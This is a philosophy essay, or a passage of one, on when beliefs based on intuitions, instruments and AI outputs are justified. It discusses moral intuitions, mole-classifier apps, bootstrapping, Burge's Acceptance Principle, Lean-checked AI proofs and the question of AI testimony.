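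People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he infected them. He got prompt, clear feedback, and it confirmed his hunches every time.

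Dermatologists get uneven feedback. They learn from a biopsy whether a suspicious mole was malignant, but if they send a patient home because a mole looks harmless, they may never find out if they were right. Their impressions of malignancy could therefore be better trained than their impressions of harmlessness, though both feel equally convincing. Kahneman and Klein warn that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

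Other people can use these conditions to decide when to rely on an expert, but they are then making an inference from evidence about the expert's training. The conditions don't settle whether the expert needs the same evidence for her own judgments to be justified. A reliabilist can say that she needs only to have had the training. A phenomenal conservative will say that even the political forecaster has some justification for his hunches until he learns of Tetlock's evidence that such forecasts are unreliable.

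### Moral intuitions as learned values

Moral intuitions may also result from training. The psychologist Fiery Cushman has suggested that some of them come from rewards and punishments, through a process called model-free learning. *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?* (Ayars, 2016) explains and criticises the proposal.

A model-free learner stores a value for each action and adjusts it after each result. In the simplest version, the rule is:

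new value = old value + learning rate × (reward received − old value)

Suppose a child starts with a value of 0 for pushing people, each push brings a scolding worth −10, and the learning rate is 0.2. After one scolding, the value is −2. After a second, it is −2 + 0.2 × (−10 + 2), or −3.6. The child comes to dislike pushing without storing any information about why it went badly. Hungry rats that learn to press a lever for food show the same pattern. If researchers damage the part of the brain the rats need for planning, the rats keep pressing even when they are too full to want the food.

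A model-based learner instead represents the likely results of each action and searches them for the best one. This takes much more computation, but the learner can change its behaviour as soon as it learns that the consequences have changed.

Cushman uses the two systems to explain why most people think it permissible to flip a switch that diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, even though one person dies and five live in both cases. On Cushman's account, model-based thinking favours saving the five in both, but pushing people has led to tears and reprimands in the past, while flipping switches hasn't. Cushman and colleagues found that people who pretended to do violent things, such as smacking a doll against a table, had a measurable stress response although they knew that nobody would be hurt, and that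 the response was weaker when they only watched. In another study, a dislike of performing such actions predicted opposition to sacrificing one person for several, while a dislike of harmful outcomes did not.

Ayars first objects that aversion isn't moral condemnation. In the example given, Sam is at his regular coffee shop during an armed robbery and can't bear cafés afterwards, but he doesn't conclude that drinking coffee in them is wrong. Moral condemnation seems to require something else, perhaps recognizing that an action breaks a rule.

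The proposal also predicts that people with different histories will judge differently. Boys generally have more experience of physical force than girls, but in a study of 8,778 people, men were only slightly more willing than women to accept the sacrifice. Children as young as three condemn the push. This evidence is indirect, and Ayars allows that a small amount of early experience might be enough for everyone.

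Finally, people judge harm worse when it is a means to an end than when it is a foreseen side effect. Cushman compares aiming to harm someone, which has led to bad outcomes in the past, with aiming to divert a train, which has not. Ayars replies that the relevant comparison is between intended harm and foreseen harm, and the victim suffers in both. Children are also usually scolded for breaking something even if they explain that they foresaw the breakage but didn't intend it. Ayars regards these as challenges to the current version of the theory, and suggests that learned aversion may work together with moral rules.

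Sam's case also limits what a phenomenal conservative can say about learned aversion. Loev (2022), in *Affectivism about intuitions*, argues that intuitions are mild emotional experiences that present something as true or false and incline a person to agree or disagree. If so, learning from punishment could produce a moral seeming. But Sam's dread doesn't present anything as wrong, so it gives him no justification for a moral belief. Pushing a man in front of a train does seem wrong to most people, and according to Huemer's survey in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is good enough reason to believe that it is wrong, unless there are defeaters. Someone who accepts Cushman's explanation might have a defeater, because being scolded on the playground is not obviously a guide to whether pushing the man is right.

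### Good learning from bad examples

Other philosophers are more hopeful about the same psychology. *The affective dog and its rational tale* (Railton 2014) draws on research that portrays emotion as a flexible learning system instead of crude reflexes. In one example, a lawyer senses that a trial is going badly although everything appears to be in order. Her feeling is based on years of watching jurors and clients, and it turns out to be right.

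Learning can be rational and still lead to mistakes. Suppose someone hears the unfamiliar word "fep" applied to three Dalmatians. People tend to conclude that it means "Dalmatian", since three Dalmatians in a row would be a surprising coincidence if it meant "dog". But if the speaker was using the word wrongly, the learner will be mistaken despite reasoning well. Moral learning can go wrong in the same way. A child whose friends laugh whenever she mocks a newcomer may correctly learn what her friends reward, and come to feel that mockery is harmless.

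A sophisticated learning process is therefore not enough to justify trusting its results without reflection. A philosopher who rests an argument on a moral intuition also needs some reason to think that the feelings and reactions it came from were a good guide to morality. This requirement applies to people who offer intuitions as evidence to others, and it doesn't imply that someone must study psychology before believing that cruelty is wrong.

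Greene (2017) questions Railton's optimism on similar grounds, arguing that good moral intuitions require both representative experience and training towards the right values. On this view, the footbridge case is a poor test of intuition, because in ordinary life pushing someone off a bridge doesn't save five people. A feeling that is usually right about pushing people may therefore be wrong in this case.

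It is also hard to check whether the training worked. Musschenga (2010), in *The epistemic value of intuitive moral judgements*, points out that researchers can test intuitions where people agree on what counts as a correct answer. If doctors agree that a donor heart should go to the patient who needs it most, their quick judgments can be compared with a careful ranking of need. There is no such agreement about, say, genetically modifying animals to produce medicines, so intuitions about it cannot be checked in this way. Hutton argues in *Unreliable Emotions & Ethical Knowledge* that even unreliable emotions can provide ethical knowledge if people attend to signs that a particular emotion is misleading. That would help with feelings that mislead in recognisable ways, but much less with a prejudice that everyone around the person shares.

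### Intuitions that predict and intuitions that express

Perhaps some intuitions don't have to be reliable. In *When do intuitions need to be reliable?*, Anthony DiGiovanni distinguishes two things people do when they report an intuition. One is to offer it as a predictor, as when a chess player says that a position feels better for White. It then makes sense to ask how reliable the feeling is. A grandmaster's feeling is much better evidence than a beginner's because the grandmaster has had years of feedback from wins and losses. An intuition about what one would believe after more thought is also a predictor.

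At other times, people who report an intuition are expressing how compelling they find a principle. For example, someone may find it arbitrary to give two outcomes different probabilities when they know nothing that distinguishes the outcomes. DiGiovanni thinks it would be a mistake to ask for this intuition's track record, just as it would be odd to reject the law of non-contradiction because nobody has experience of worlds where it fails. People can still reject such intuitions for other reasons.

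Someone who says "It's wrong to push the man" might mean that a strong reaction is evidence of some deeper difference between the footbridge and the switch, in which case Cushman's account of where the reaction came from is relevant. Or they might be expressing a conviction that pushing him is wrong even if there is no deeper difference. DiGiovanni has little sympathy for that conviction but doesn't think its problem is unreliability. A dermatologist's impression that a mole is malignant can only be a claim about the mole, so it is always fair to ask how often such impressions are right.

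Moral realists, who believe that moral facts don't depend on what anyone thinks, can reject the exemption. DiGiovanni acknowledges in a footnote that, for a realist, saying how compelling a principle seems is supposed to be the same as offering the intuition as a predictor of the moral truth. The realist can therefore ask whether such intuitions are reliable, but has to answer without an independent way to check which are true.

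## The view that belief in an output rests on evidence about the instrument

On the inferential view, a person who believes a program's label for a mole needs evidence that the program is accurate. This might be a hospital's comparison of the program's labels with biopsy results, or the word of someone who has seen such a comparison. On this view, people don't need similar evidence about their eyesight to believe what they see. Moral intuitions can't be checked against laboratory results in this way.

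### Sosa on senses and instruments

Ernest Sosa claimed in a 2006 chapter that people are justified by default in accepting what their senses deliver, but need a rational basis for accepting what their instruments deliver (quoted in Grindrod 2019, *Computational beliefs*). An instrument's deliverance is the proposition it presents as true, such as that the room is at 20°C. For Sosa, a deliverance is reliable only if the instrument is built and placed so that it would not easily deliver a falsehood on that subject. Placement matters because even an accurate thermometer gives the wrong temperature for the room if it hangs above a radiator.

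Faulkner's (2007) review, *Lackey and Sosa, "The Epistemology of Testimony"*, also describes a complication in Sosa's chapter. People who use a satnav presume that it is reliable, and can justify this by what others have told them or by generalising from past use. But Sosa denies that all knowledge from instruments reduces to induction, because the instruments people depend on most are their own perceptual systems. If eyes are instruments too, the fact that an app is an instrument can't explain why it needs a rational basis.

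A natural revision of this view is to require evidence only about sources that people can check independently. They can check a thermometer this way, but not all their senses at once. The revision is plausible, but some programs cannot be checked independently.

An example in *Is Cartesian Skepticism Too Cartesian?* (Vogel 2019) also challenges the contrast. Charlie sees a pattern on his television screen and infers, from what he knows about televisions, that an opera is beginning. He then plugs the television's cable into a socket in his head that connects to his brain's visual system. Now he has a visual experience of the opera and infers nothing from a screen. Vogel thinks Charlie is no better placed to know about the opera than when he watched the screen, because the cable gives him no new power to tell one situation from another.

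If that is right, removing the screen doesn't by itself make anyone's belief better justified. Mei, who no longer notices the word on her app, gains no justification just from reaching her belief in fewer steps. But Vogel's example doesn't settle whether Charlie needs evidence about the cable, since he plugged it in himself and knows what it carries.

### Grindrod's classification

Grindrod calls a belief computational if someone forms it on the basis of a machine-learning algorithm's output. His main example is a driver who believes there is a traffic jam on the King's Road because Google Maps shows one. He accepts that such beliefs can be justified and amount to knowledge, and asks what sort of beliefs they are.

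The beliefs a driver forms from the app's output aren't memories. They aren't perceptual either, because seeing the phone justifies the driver at most in believing that the app is displaying a certain message. Grindrod also denies that they rest on testimony, since an app has no beliefs and no intention to communicate. Inference is a more promising candidate, but the algorithm does most of the inferring, going from the locations of a huge number of phones to a conclusion about one road. The driver doesn't draw that inference and deserves no credit or blame for whether it succeeds.

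Grindrod concludes that computational beliefs are instrumental, like a belief about the temperature from reading a thermometer. Sosa says only that people who use instruments implicitly assume the instruments are reliable. Grindrod goes further and holds that a successful computational belief depends on a short inference in which the user appeals to beliefs about the instrument. The driver's premises would be that the app shows a jam and that the app is reliable about jams. Idris reasons this way about his mole.

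The resulting position is reductionism about computational beliefs, which holds that coming from a source such as an app does not by itself give a belief any justification. The believer always needs further positive reasons.

Grindrod, like Pryor on the fuel gauge, describes what justifies the belief, not how it came about. People may take shortcuts in reasoning as long as a wider set of beliefs supports the conclusion. Mei's instant belief about a mole could therefore be inferential in this sense if what she knows about the app sustains it.

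### Three arguments for positive reasons

Grindrod first argues that the usual objection to reductionism about testimony, that people rarely have enough evidence about the speakers they believe, doesn't apply to apps. Apps are easier to assess than people because they have no motive to mislead and behave more consistently. A driver can find that Google Maps has been right several times, hear from a friend that it is good, or reason that a large company would not have released a bad app.

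This answers an objection to the view more than it supports the view. It shows that users can often meet the requirement, but it doesn't show that there is one. The point about consistency also needs qualifying, because a program with fixed settings treats identical pictures identically but can be much less accurate on a different kind of picture, as Moleanalyzer pro's "benign" labels were on ordinary close-ups.

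The second argument is an example in which an app appears on Bertrand's phone and displays messages about who has read his journal articles and whether they enjoyed them. One message says that a reader in California was not particularly impressed. The app gives no information about how it works or how accurate it is, and no well-known company seems to have made it. Grindrod thinks Bertrand has no default justification for believing the messages.

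The third argument is that Tyler Burge's case for a default entitlement to believe other people depends on people being rational sources, and that apps are not rational sources.

The argument therefore depends largely on the case of Bertrand. Almost everyone will agree that he shouldn't believe the app, but there are two possible explanations, and only one supports Grindrod.

### A premise or a shield against doubt

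Suppose Idris forgets the celebrity's advertisement and reads a good published trial of his mole app. What he learns might be a premise that, together with the label, supports his belief about the mole. Alternatively, the label might justify the belief by itself, and the trial might only protect it from doubts. Stewart Cohen (2010) describes theories of perception that have this second structure, including Pryor's dogmatism. In these theories, information about reliability matters only as a possible defeater.

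Malmgren's test would be to take away what Idris knows about the trial, without giving him any reason for doubt, and see whether he loses his justification. This is almost impossible with real adults, because they know that some apps are excellent and others are bad. If they have no information about a particular app, they already have a reason to hesitate.

Another test is whether reasonable confidence in an output rises and falls with the evidence about the instrument. If a clinic tells Idris that 62 per cent of "benign" labels are right on pictures like his, and then corrects the figure to 82 per cent, he should become more confident that his mole is harmless, although the word on his screen is the same. This is what one would expect if the evidence served as a premise. A defender of default justification can answer that the lower figure was a partial defeater, which the correction removed.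 Evidence can also strengthen a belief that was already justified. Someone who learns that they have unusually sharp eyesight may become surer of what they see, but few would conclude that their earlier visual beliefs had needed a premise about their eyesight.

The defender still has to explain how confident Idris should be before he hears any accuracy figure. The word "benign" does not settle whether a reader should be 55 or 95 per cent sure, whereas for an ordinary experience of a lamp in good light there is at least a natural answer. This favours treating accuracy as a premise, though not decisively, because there is also no obvious level of confidence to have in a stranger's bare assertion.

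Bertrand's lack of justification is poor evidence that he needed a premise, because what he knows would defeat even a default justification. He presumably knows that phones can't usually detect whether somebody in California enjoyed an article, and that software that installs itself is often malicious.

A better example would remove Bertrand's reasons for doubt. Suppose the unexplained app shows only the temperature outside. It now seems quite reasonable for him to believe it, but he also knows that phones commonly show the temperature and usually get it right, so removing the defeater has given him a premise to reason from. Other variations tend to have the same problem, since whatever makes an app look unsuspicious is usually some evidence in its favour.

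Separating the two requires a believer who knows nothing either way. Suppose a child who has never come across any device finds a box with a lamp that lights up whenever it is raining beyond the hills. When it lights up, she finds herself believing that it is raining there. She has no reason to distrust the lamp, yet she seems no more justified than Truetemp with the odd sound in his head. This example supports Grindrod's conclusion better than his own does. Its weakness is that the lamp has no meaning for the child, whereas an app displays a sentence. If the box displayed "It is raining beyond the hills" in her own language, her belief would look more reasonable. That may be because sentences carry some default authority, or because she would be right to suspect that a person was behind this one. Someone who accepts Goldman's verdict on Rosa will reject the intuition about the lamp anyway,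 as they reject the intuition that Rosa needs evidence.

### Where evidence of accuracy comes from

If users do need a premise about accuracy, most of them will get it from other people. Goldberg, in *Epistemically engineered environments*, suggests that they can support such a premise without knowing anything about the particular device, because designers and manufacturers follow social practices that include norms about how reliable instruments should be. A person who is familiar with these practices can infer that the makers of an unfamiliar instrument have probably kept to the norms. A patient who has never heard of a mole app, but knows roughly how clinics choose their equipment, would then have more evidence for trusting the app if a clinic used it than if she found it in an online shop.

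Goldberg thinks these practices can also count against a belief. If an instrument is unreliable because someone failed to do what users were entitled to expect, that failure can defeat the user's justification, even in some stopped-clock cases. This suggests that the belief of the doctor whose program a faulty update broke overnight may be unjustified if she was entitled to expect the hospital to test its updates, though an internalist will reject this.

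A clinic's or company's assurance that an instrument is accurate must itself rest on evidence. For a mercury thermometer, part of that evidence is an understanding of how it works. Grindrod points out that even people who don't understand a satnav belong to a community in which somebody does, but that nobody can follow exactly how a learning algorithm reaches its results. He uses this to argue that computational beliefs leave a gap in responsibility. When nobody can follow the calculation, the case for a program's accuracy has to rest mostly on its record, and compiling that record requires another way to find the right answers.

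### A track record made from the program's own labels

Suppose that a clinic acquires a new classifier and has no evidence about its accuracy. A member of staff runs it on a thousand photographs and reasons as follows about each mole:

1. The program labelled this mole "malignant".
2. This mole is malignant. (She believes the label.)
3. So the program was right about this mole.

After a thousand photographs, she has a perfect record and concludes that the program is extremely reliable. The record is no evidence of this, because a useless program would have produced the same one.

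Philosophers call this bootstrapping, or the problem of easy knowledge. In Vogel's original example, Roxanne believes whatever her fuel gauge shows and then concludes that the gauge read correctly. In Cohen's version, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Reliabilism*, someone sees that a table is red, infers that their colour vision worked, and repeats this until they seem to have good evidence that it is reliable.

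The record is no evidence that the program is reliable, because it checks the program's labels against themselves. Suppose the clinic thinks the program is equally likely to be right 90 per cent of the time or only half the time. If biopsies of ten moles agree with nine of the labels, that result is about 40 times as probable on the first hypothesis as on the second, so the probability that the program is right 90 per cent of the time rises from 50 to about 98 per cent. If the clinic instead uses the program's own labels as the correct answers, all ten are certain to match on either hypothesis, so the probability stays at 50 per cent however many photographs the clinic adds.

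Bootstrapping is a problem for any theory on which step 2 can be justified without evidence about the program. For example, if reading "malignant" on a reliable app justifies Rosa's belief about the mole, she seems able to go on to step 3 and start compiling a record. The inferential view's greatest advantage is probably that it blocks this reasoning at step 2, which nobody may take until they have evidence that the labels are accurate.

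*Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* discusses one reliabilist reply, that bootstrapping is itself an unreliable process. People can apply it to bad sources as easily as to good ones, and every source passes. Vogel objects that this reply requires a way to decide which process to assess, and that it is hard to say where the unreliability comes in when each step looks fine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, William Alston held that a track record built from sense perception can justify belief in perception's reliability, provided that perceptual beliefs don't need such justification beforehand. This is very hard to accept for a mole program, and Sosa, in *Knowing Full Well* (2011), denies that a record compiled in this way could adequately justify trusting a gauge.

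Wright (2011) gives a more promising reply in *Frictional coherentism?*, arguing that a test supports a claim only if the tester would be able to notice flaws in the evidence. The clinic's employee could not notice a wrong label, since she would believe it. Wright thinks this principle is at worst an oversimplification of something correct. Someone like Pryor can adopt it and still hold that experience justifies beliefs without prior evidence. It suits a strict reliabilist less well, because it gives weight to how the test looks to the tester.

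Even so, Wright sees a difficulty before anyone compiles a record, because merely concluding that the program was right *this time* already seems illegitimate. Vogel illustrates this with a burglar alarm that texts its owner that there is an intruder if someone breaks in, but also if the alarm short-circuits. An engineer then reprograms the owner's phone so that, whenever this text arrives, the phone also displays a message that the cause was not a short circuit. The new message follows logically from the old one, but the alarm still can't detect electrical faults. Vogel concludes that the owner can't learn from the second message that there was no short circuit, and can't learn it by making the same inference in their head either. Similarly, a mole app would be no more informative if it added "This label is not a mistake" to every result.

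Bootstrapping can also affect part of a record unintentionally. For example, a hospital might test a program on 1,000 moles, 100 of which are malignant. The program labels 100 moles "malignant" and is right about 60 of them, so it misses 40 cancers. The hospital biopsies only the moles with that label and records all the others as benign. Its records will show 960 correct labels and no missed cancers, when the true figures are 920 and 40. Some of the 40 patients may return later, leading the hospital to correct the record, but until then its only evidence for the "benign" labels is the labels themselves.

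### When nobody has an independent check

The inferential view avoids bootstrapping by requiring that evidence about an instrument come from another source, so it is hardest to satisfy when no other source is available. Requiring such evidence for every source would lead to the regress that Huemer describes. Requiring it only for instruments avoids the regress as long as the senses, or other instruments checked against the senses, can supply the evidence.

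Wright avoids the regress by allowing that people may rationally trust some sources without evidence. A source can then provide knowledge if the person either knows that it is reliable or is entitled to trust that it is. Wright argues partly that every enquiry takes something untested for granted, and that attempts to test it only bring in further assumptions of the same kind. This is persuasive about memory or basic logic, but much less so about a mole program, because a biopsy can test the program without assuming that it is accurate. Biopsy diagnoses can also be wrong, which will affect the program's measured record, but those errors are not the program's own.

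Robertson (2019), in *Machine learning as a source of epistemic justification*, asks whether machine learning is a distinct source of justification alongside those philosophers usually list, which are perception, memory, testimony, introspection and reason. On her account, a new source must involve a capacity that the existing ones lack, and that capacity must determine some possible beliefs that could not be justified without it. Electron microscopy qualifies as a secondary source, meaning one outside the believer, but a program that identifies seismic events does not, because it only extends people's ability to calculate. Robertson thinks that a program that classifies lung images by cancer risk might qualify, but that this needs further argument.

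Grindrod's reductionism and Robertson's suggestion are compatible, since a source could be new and still require evidence of its reliability. But they are awkward to combine, because if a program is the only possible source of justification for certain beliefs, nobody can check those beliefs directly by other means. People can do less to confirm a program's outputs as the program adds more to what they could otherwise find out.

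There are indirect ways around this. People can compare an electron microscope with an ordinary one on objects that both can show, and then trust the electron microscope on smaller objects. Doctors can wait several years to see which patients develop lung cancer. But this evidence covers only the cases that someone checked, and a further premise has to connect them with the rest. Physics supports that premise for a microscope, but there is usually much less support for it with an opaque classifier. A defender of the inferential view should probably accept that without such a premise, people aren't justified in believing the output, however accurate it may be. A reliabilist will regard that as a reason to reject the view.

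An AI system that acts on a built-in scoring component may always be in this position. If it can judge answers only by their scores, it cannot learn whether the scores are any good from the fact that its chosen answers scored highly. Its developers may have test results, but these are not evidence for the system unless it has access to them. One could say that the component is more like an eye than an app, so the system may rely on it by default. But if eyes are exempt from the need for evidence because people have nothing else to check them with, the exemption has a strange consequence here. A system that could test its answers, for example by running the code it had written, would need evidence about its scores, while a more limited system with the same component would not.

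## Default entitlement to accept what a computer reports

Tyler Burge uses a different test for whether people need evidence to trust a source. He asks whether the source does part of a person's reasoning, not whether anyone can check it. Memory does, so people may trust it by default, but a thermometer doesn't. In a 1998 paper, he argued that people can be entitled to trust a computer in the same way as memory.

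### The Acceptance Principle

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, an entitlement in Burge's sense doesn't consist in having reasons, and people can have one without understanding it or being able to explain it. Burge thinks people are entitled to rely on perception, memory, reasoning and the word of others.

According to Burge's Acceptance Principle, a listener who understands a claim presented as true is entitled to believe it unless there are stronger reasons not to. *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham 2016) gives the example of a stranger who says that she grew up in Spokane and that its weather is nothing like Seattle's. On Burge's view, a listener who knows nothing for or against her honesty may simply believe her. Philosophers who follow David Hume think the listener first needs evidence that she is sincere and well informed.

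Burge argues for the principle in three steps. Intelligible speech is a sign of thought. Thought is a sign of a rational source, meaning one that has beliefs and aims and can reason about them. People can rely on rational sources to present the truth, other things being equal. The last step looks the weakest, since a rational person may have good reason to lie. According to Graham, Burge's theory requires only that what people say is usually true in normal conditions, roughly those in which people acquired the ability to understand speech. Someone who meets a habitual liar and notices nothing wrong is outside those conditions but is still entitled to accept what the liar says.

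Graham accepts the principle but doubts that it follows from the nature of reason alone. Perhaps people mostly tell the truth because of contingent facts about human social life. If so, the principle does not support believing a machine's sentences until someone shows that similar facts hold for machines.

### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1977 with a computer's help. Duede and Davey describe the method in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*. Appel and Haken first argued that the theorem would follow if four colours were enough for each of 1,834 particular graphs, which are networks of points and lines. A supercomputer then took over a month to check them all. No human could work through its calculation, and there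 is still no proof that people can check without a computer.

In 1979 Thomas Tymoczko argued that belief in the four-color theorem, which had been proved with a computer, rests partly on the premise that carefully written programs reliably produce true results. Nobody can establish that premise by pure thought, so he concluded that the theorem was an empirical result, like one from a laboratory. Sosa and Grindrod treat instruments such as thermometers the same way, holding that beliefs based on their readings rest partly on a premise about their reliability.

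Burge's reply starts from memory. Halfway through a long proof, a mathematician may wonder whether she has already proved a certain lemma (a minor result that the proof uses), and recall that she did so this morning. She hasn't done an experiment on her brain, and she doesn't need to test her memory before continuing. She infers the lemma from the reasoning she remembers, not from the fact that she remembers proving it. If she inferred it from that fact, as Duede and Davey point out, mathematical papers would have to be full of claims about their authors' memories.

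Burge thinks Appel and Haken were in the same position. Their program went through the cases as they would have, only faster and without getting tired. They could in principle have said, at any moment, which graph it was examining and how far it had got. Duede and Davey call such a program mathematically transparent. Because it carried out Appel and Haken's own reasoning, they could infer the theorem from that reasoning, with no premise about computers. They would have lost their justification if they had learned that the machine was faulty, but they didn't first need evidence that it was working.

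Tymoczko's supporters can point out that Appel and Haken did test their program. Duede and Davey answer that the tests showed the machine could do this kind of reasoning, and that the reasoning itself supports the theorem. They are distinguishing between using the tests as a premise and using them to protect the belief from doubt, a distinction that is as hard to test here as it was with Idris and his app. Few mathematicians would have believed the result without any tests.

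Whether belief in the theorem is a priori is a separate question from whether it is non-inferential with respect to the computer. The belief is a priori if its support doesn't come from sense experience, and non-inferential if no belief about the machine's reliability has to support it. Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, reports that by 2011 Burge had given up the claim that people can have a priori justification for believing what others tell them, because they have to see or hear the words. The same objection seems to apply to the computer's result, since somebody has to read the printout. But Burge still holds that accepting another person's word needs no supporting inference, and this is the part of his view that bears on whether outputs can justify beliefs directly.

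### Networks that nobody can follow

Duede and Davey accept Burge's account of Appel and Haken but deny that it extends to trained networks. They imagine a mathematician who trains a network on many graphs, some known to be four-colourable and some known not to be. The network has never made a mistake on new graphs. The mathematician then gives it the 1,834 graphs, and after about a minute it classifies all of them as four-colourable.

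People know how the training works and can inspect every number in the finished network. But they can't say what method it uses to judge a graph, so they can't regard it as doing their reasoning for them. The network's record gives the mathematician only inductive support for the theorem, though that support is strong. Burge says something similar about a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. A long run of correct results would be a good reason to believe the genius's next claim, but Duede and Davey don't think it would give anyone mathematical knowledge.

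If this is right, the entitlement doesn't help Rosa. Moleanalyzer pro is as opaque as the imaginary graph classifier, makes far more mistakes, and deals with a subject that people couldn't settle by reasoning. Someone who accepts all of Duede and Davey's position should therefore agree with Grindrod about moles and with Burge about Appel and Haken's proof.

An opaque system can still lead to mathematical knowledge if it produces a proof along with its answer. A transparent program can then check that the proof starts from genuine axioms and that each step follows an accepted rule. Duede and Davey argue that the entitlement then applies to what the checker reports. This holds even if nobody understands how the network found the proof, or if the proof is too long for any human to read.

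### A conjecture proved by an AI system

In November 2026 an AI system supplied a real example. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture concerns yes-or-no questions about a long random string of 0s and 1s. If the conjecture is true, then for all but a small fraction of strings, a quantum computer can't answer such questions with exponentially fewer looks at the string than an ordinary computer needs.

PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the announcement by the startup Physical Superintelligence, explains the mathematics. After a quantum computer has looked at the string T times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can estimate that probability cheaply if a few bits matter much more than the rest. The influence of a bit is the change in the polynomial when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all possible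 strings. One example in the announcement is

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping the fourth bit always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The third bit's influence is only 0.01. The conjecture is that any polynomial of this kind, with values between 0 and 1, has a bit whose influence is at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the variance of the polynomial's values and d is its degree. The conjectured bound doesn't depend on the number of bits. If the conjecture is true, the ordinary computer can keep reading influential bits until the remaining ones hardly affect the answer.

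PSI's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of its run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, accepted it.

Two days after the announcement, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he hadn't yet understood the proof of his own conjecture. He believes the proof is correct because it has a Lean certificate and because human experts have gone through it and understood it. Only the certificate provides the kind of support that interests Duede and Davey. The experts' verdict is testimony, and would have been a good reason for belief even if Lean had never existed.

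A proof released a month earlier separates the two. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson 2026) discusses 372 mathematical results from OpenAI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. That proof had a Lean certificate too, but the day after its release, apparently nobody had understood it. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for many years, could not read the paper without help from AI. Aaronson was nonetheless "pretty sure" it was a proof. Duede and Davey can explain why that was reasonable. They can also say that someone who understood how Lean works could already know the theorem was true.

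Lean can't check whether a formal statement means the same as the conjecture it is meant to express, so it would accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that two independent implementations of Lean repeated the check of PSI's proof, and that the project's own notes leave it to a human reader to confirm that the formal statement matches the published conjecture. AI models had written both the statement and its proof. An entitlement to trust Lean therefore covers only the belief that the formal statement is true. To conclude that the conjecture is true, someone also has to read the statement and understand it well enough to confirm the match.

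It is also unclear who has to understand the checker. Appel and Haken understood their program, but most people who read that Lean accepted a proof don't know how Lean works. If the believer must understand the checker, only a fairly small group has the entitlement, and everyone else relies on what that group says. If it is enough that somebody understands it, the believer's own grasp of the reasoning isn't needed, although that grasp is what made Appel and Haken's case resemble memory.

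### Whether transparency is the right condition

The mathematician who recalls her lemma can't say how her brain stored or retrieved it, and she knows as little about how her eyes and brain turn marks on a page into symbols. Yet Burge, Duede and Davey all count memory and vision among the resources she may trust by default, so such a resource doesn't always have to be transparent to the person using it.

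Duede and Davey could answer that this requirement applies only to things outside the person. Memory is already part of how people reason, whereas a computer has to qualify by doing what they would have done. But suppose a network learned exactly Appel and Haken's method without anyone realising. If a program qualifies just by doing the right reasoning, this network qualifies even though it is opaque. Duede and Davey would presumably reject that, since their complaint about the graph classifier is that its users don't know what algorithm it is running. But if users must know that a program is doing their reasoning, they need a justified belief about the computer, which Burge's argument was meant to avoid.

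The best reply is probably that this knowledge is a precondition of the belief and not a premise for it, just as believing that a mole is malignant requires a grasp of malignancy. Appel and Haken had to understand their program to see its printout as reasoning, but they then relied on the reasoning itself. This reply is coherent, but it means Burge and Tymoczko disagree less than they first seemed to, since both can agree that a person who knows nothing about the computer shouldn't believe the printout.

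Lyons's example of Sarah gives some support to transparency. Her brain works out a date by a sound calculation that she can't follow, and her belief seems unjustified even though the reasoning happens inside her own head. But the workings of memory are hidden too, and Sarah differs from someone with an ordinary memory in that surgeons installed her ability overnight.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge's account of perception requires reliability in the right sort of environment and a natural competence that is working properly. People don't have to understand how this competence works, so an AI system that acts on its own scoring component would not be disqualified because the component is opaque to it. It is much less clear that a component added by developers is a natural competence.

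The Acceptance Principle doesn't require transparency either. A listener can believe the stranger from Spokane about the weather without knowing how she formed her opinion. When the baffling genius says something people understand, such as that four colours are enough for any map, the principle seems to entitle them to believe it by default, whether or not this counts as mathematical knowledge. Grindrod excludes apps because they aren't rational sources, which is easy to accept for a program that classifies moles but less certain for a system that writes fluent paragraphs in defence of its answer.

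### Freiman on conversational AI

Freiman (2023) argues in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* that beliefs people get from chatbots and voice assistants fit neither theories of instruments nor theories of testimony. Theories of instruments deal with signs such as a needle or a green light, and with whether the device and the user's senses are reliable. They offer little account of the content of a sentence. Theories of testimony do cover sentences, but most assume that a testifier intends to tell somebody something, is answerable for its truth, and can be trusted in the full sense that people reserve for one another. On the usual view, machines meet none of these conditions. Elizabeth Fricker, for example, calls automated railway announcements fake testimony.

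Freiman also doesn't think a chatbot passes on the testimony of the people whose writing it was trained on, because they didn't intend to tell its users anything. He proposes a third category, technology-based belief, for cases in which the source isn't human but delivers its content in ordinary language. Freiman (2024) later suggested the term "AI-testimony" for an output that states something, that no other human was directly involved in producing or delivering, and that strikes the user as similar to what a person would say.

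Others think the ordinary concept of testimony is enough. Christopher Green argued in 2008 that a belief based on a machine's report can have the same content and standing as one based on a person's, come from the same ability in the hearer, and feel the same. Freiman objects that treating the two alike would attribute intentions and responsibility to machines. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, defends AI testimony and argues that Freiman's intermediate category, which the paper calls "quasi-testimony", is unnecessary. Weng Hong also thinks that accepting AI testimony brings its own problems and that norms are needed to deal with them. *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a forum post, takes the opposite position because readers care about the mind behind the words and language models, as of 2025, have no mind of the relevant kind.

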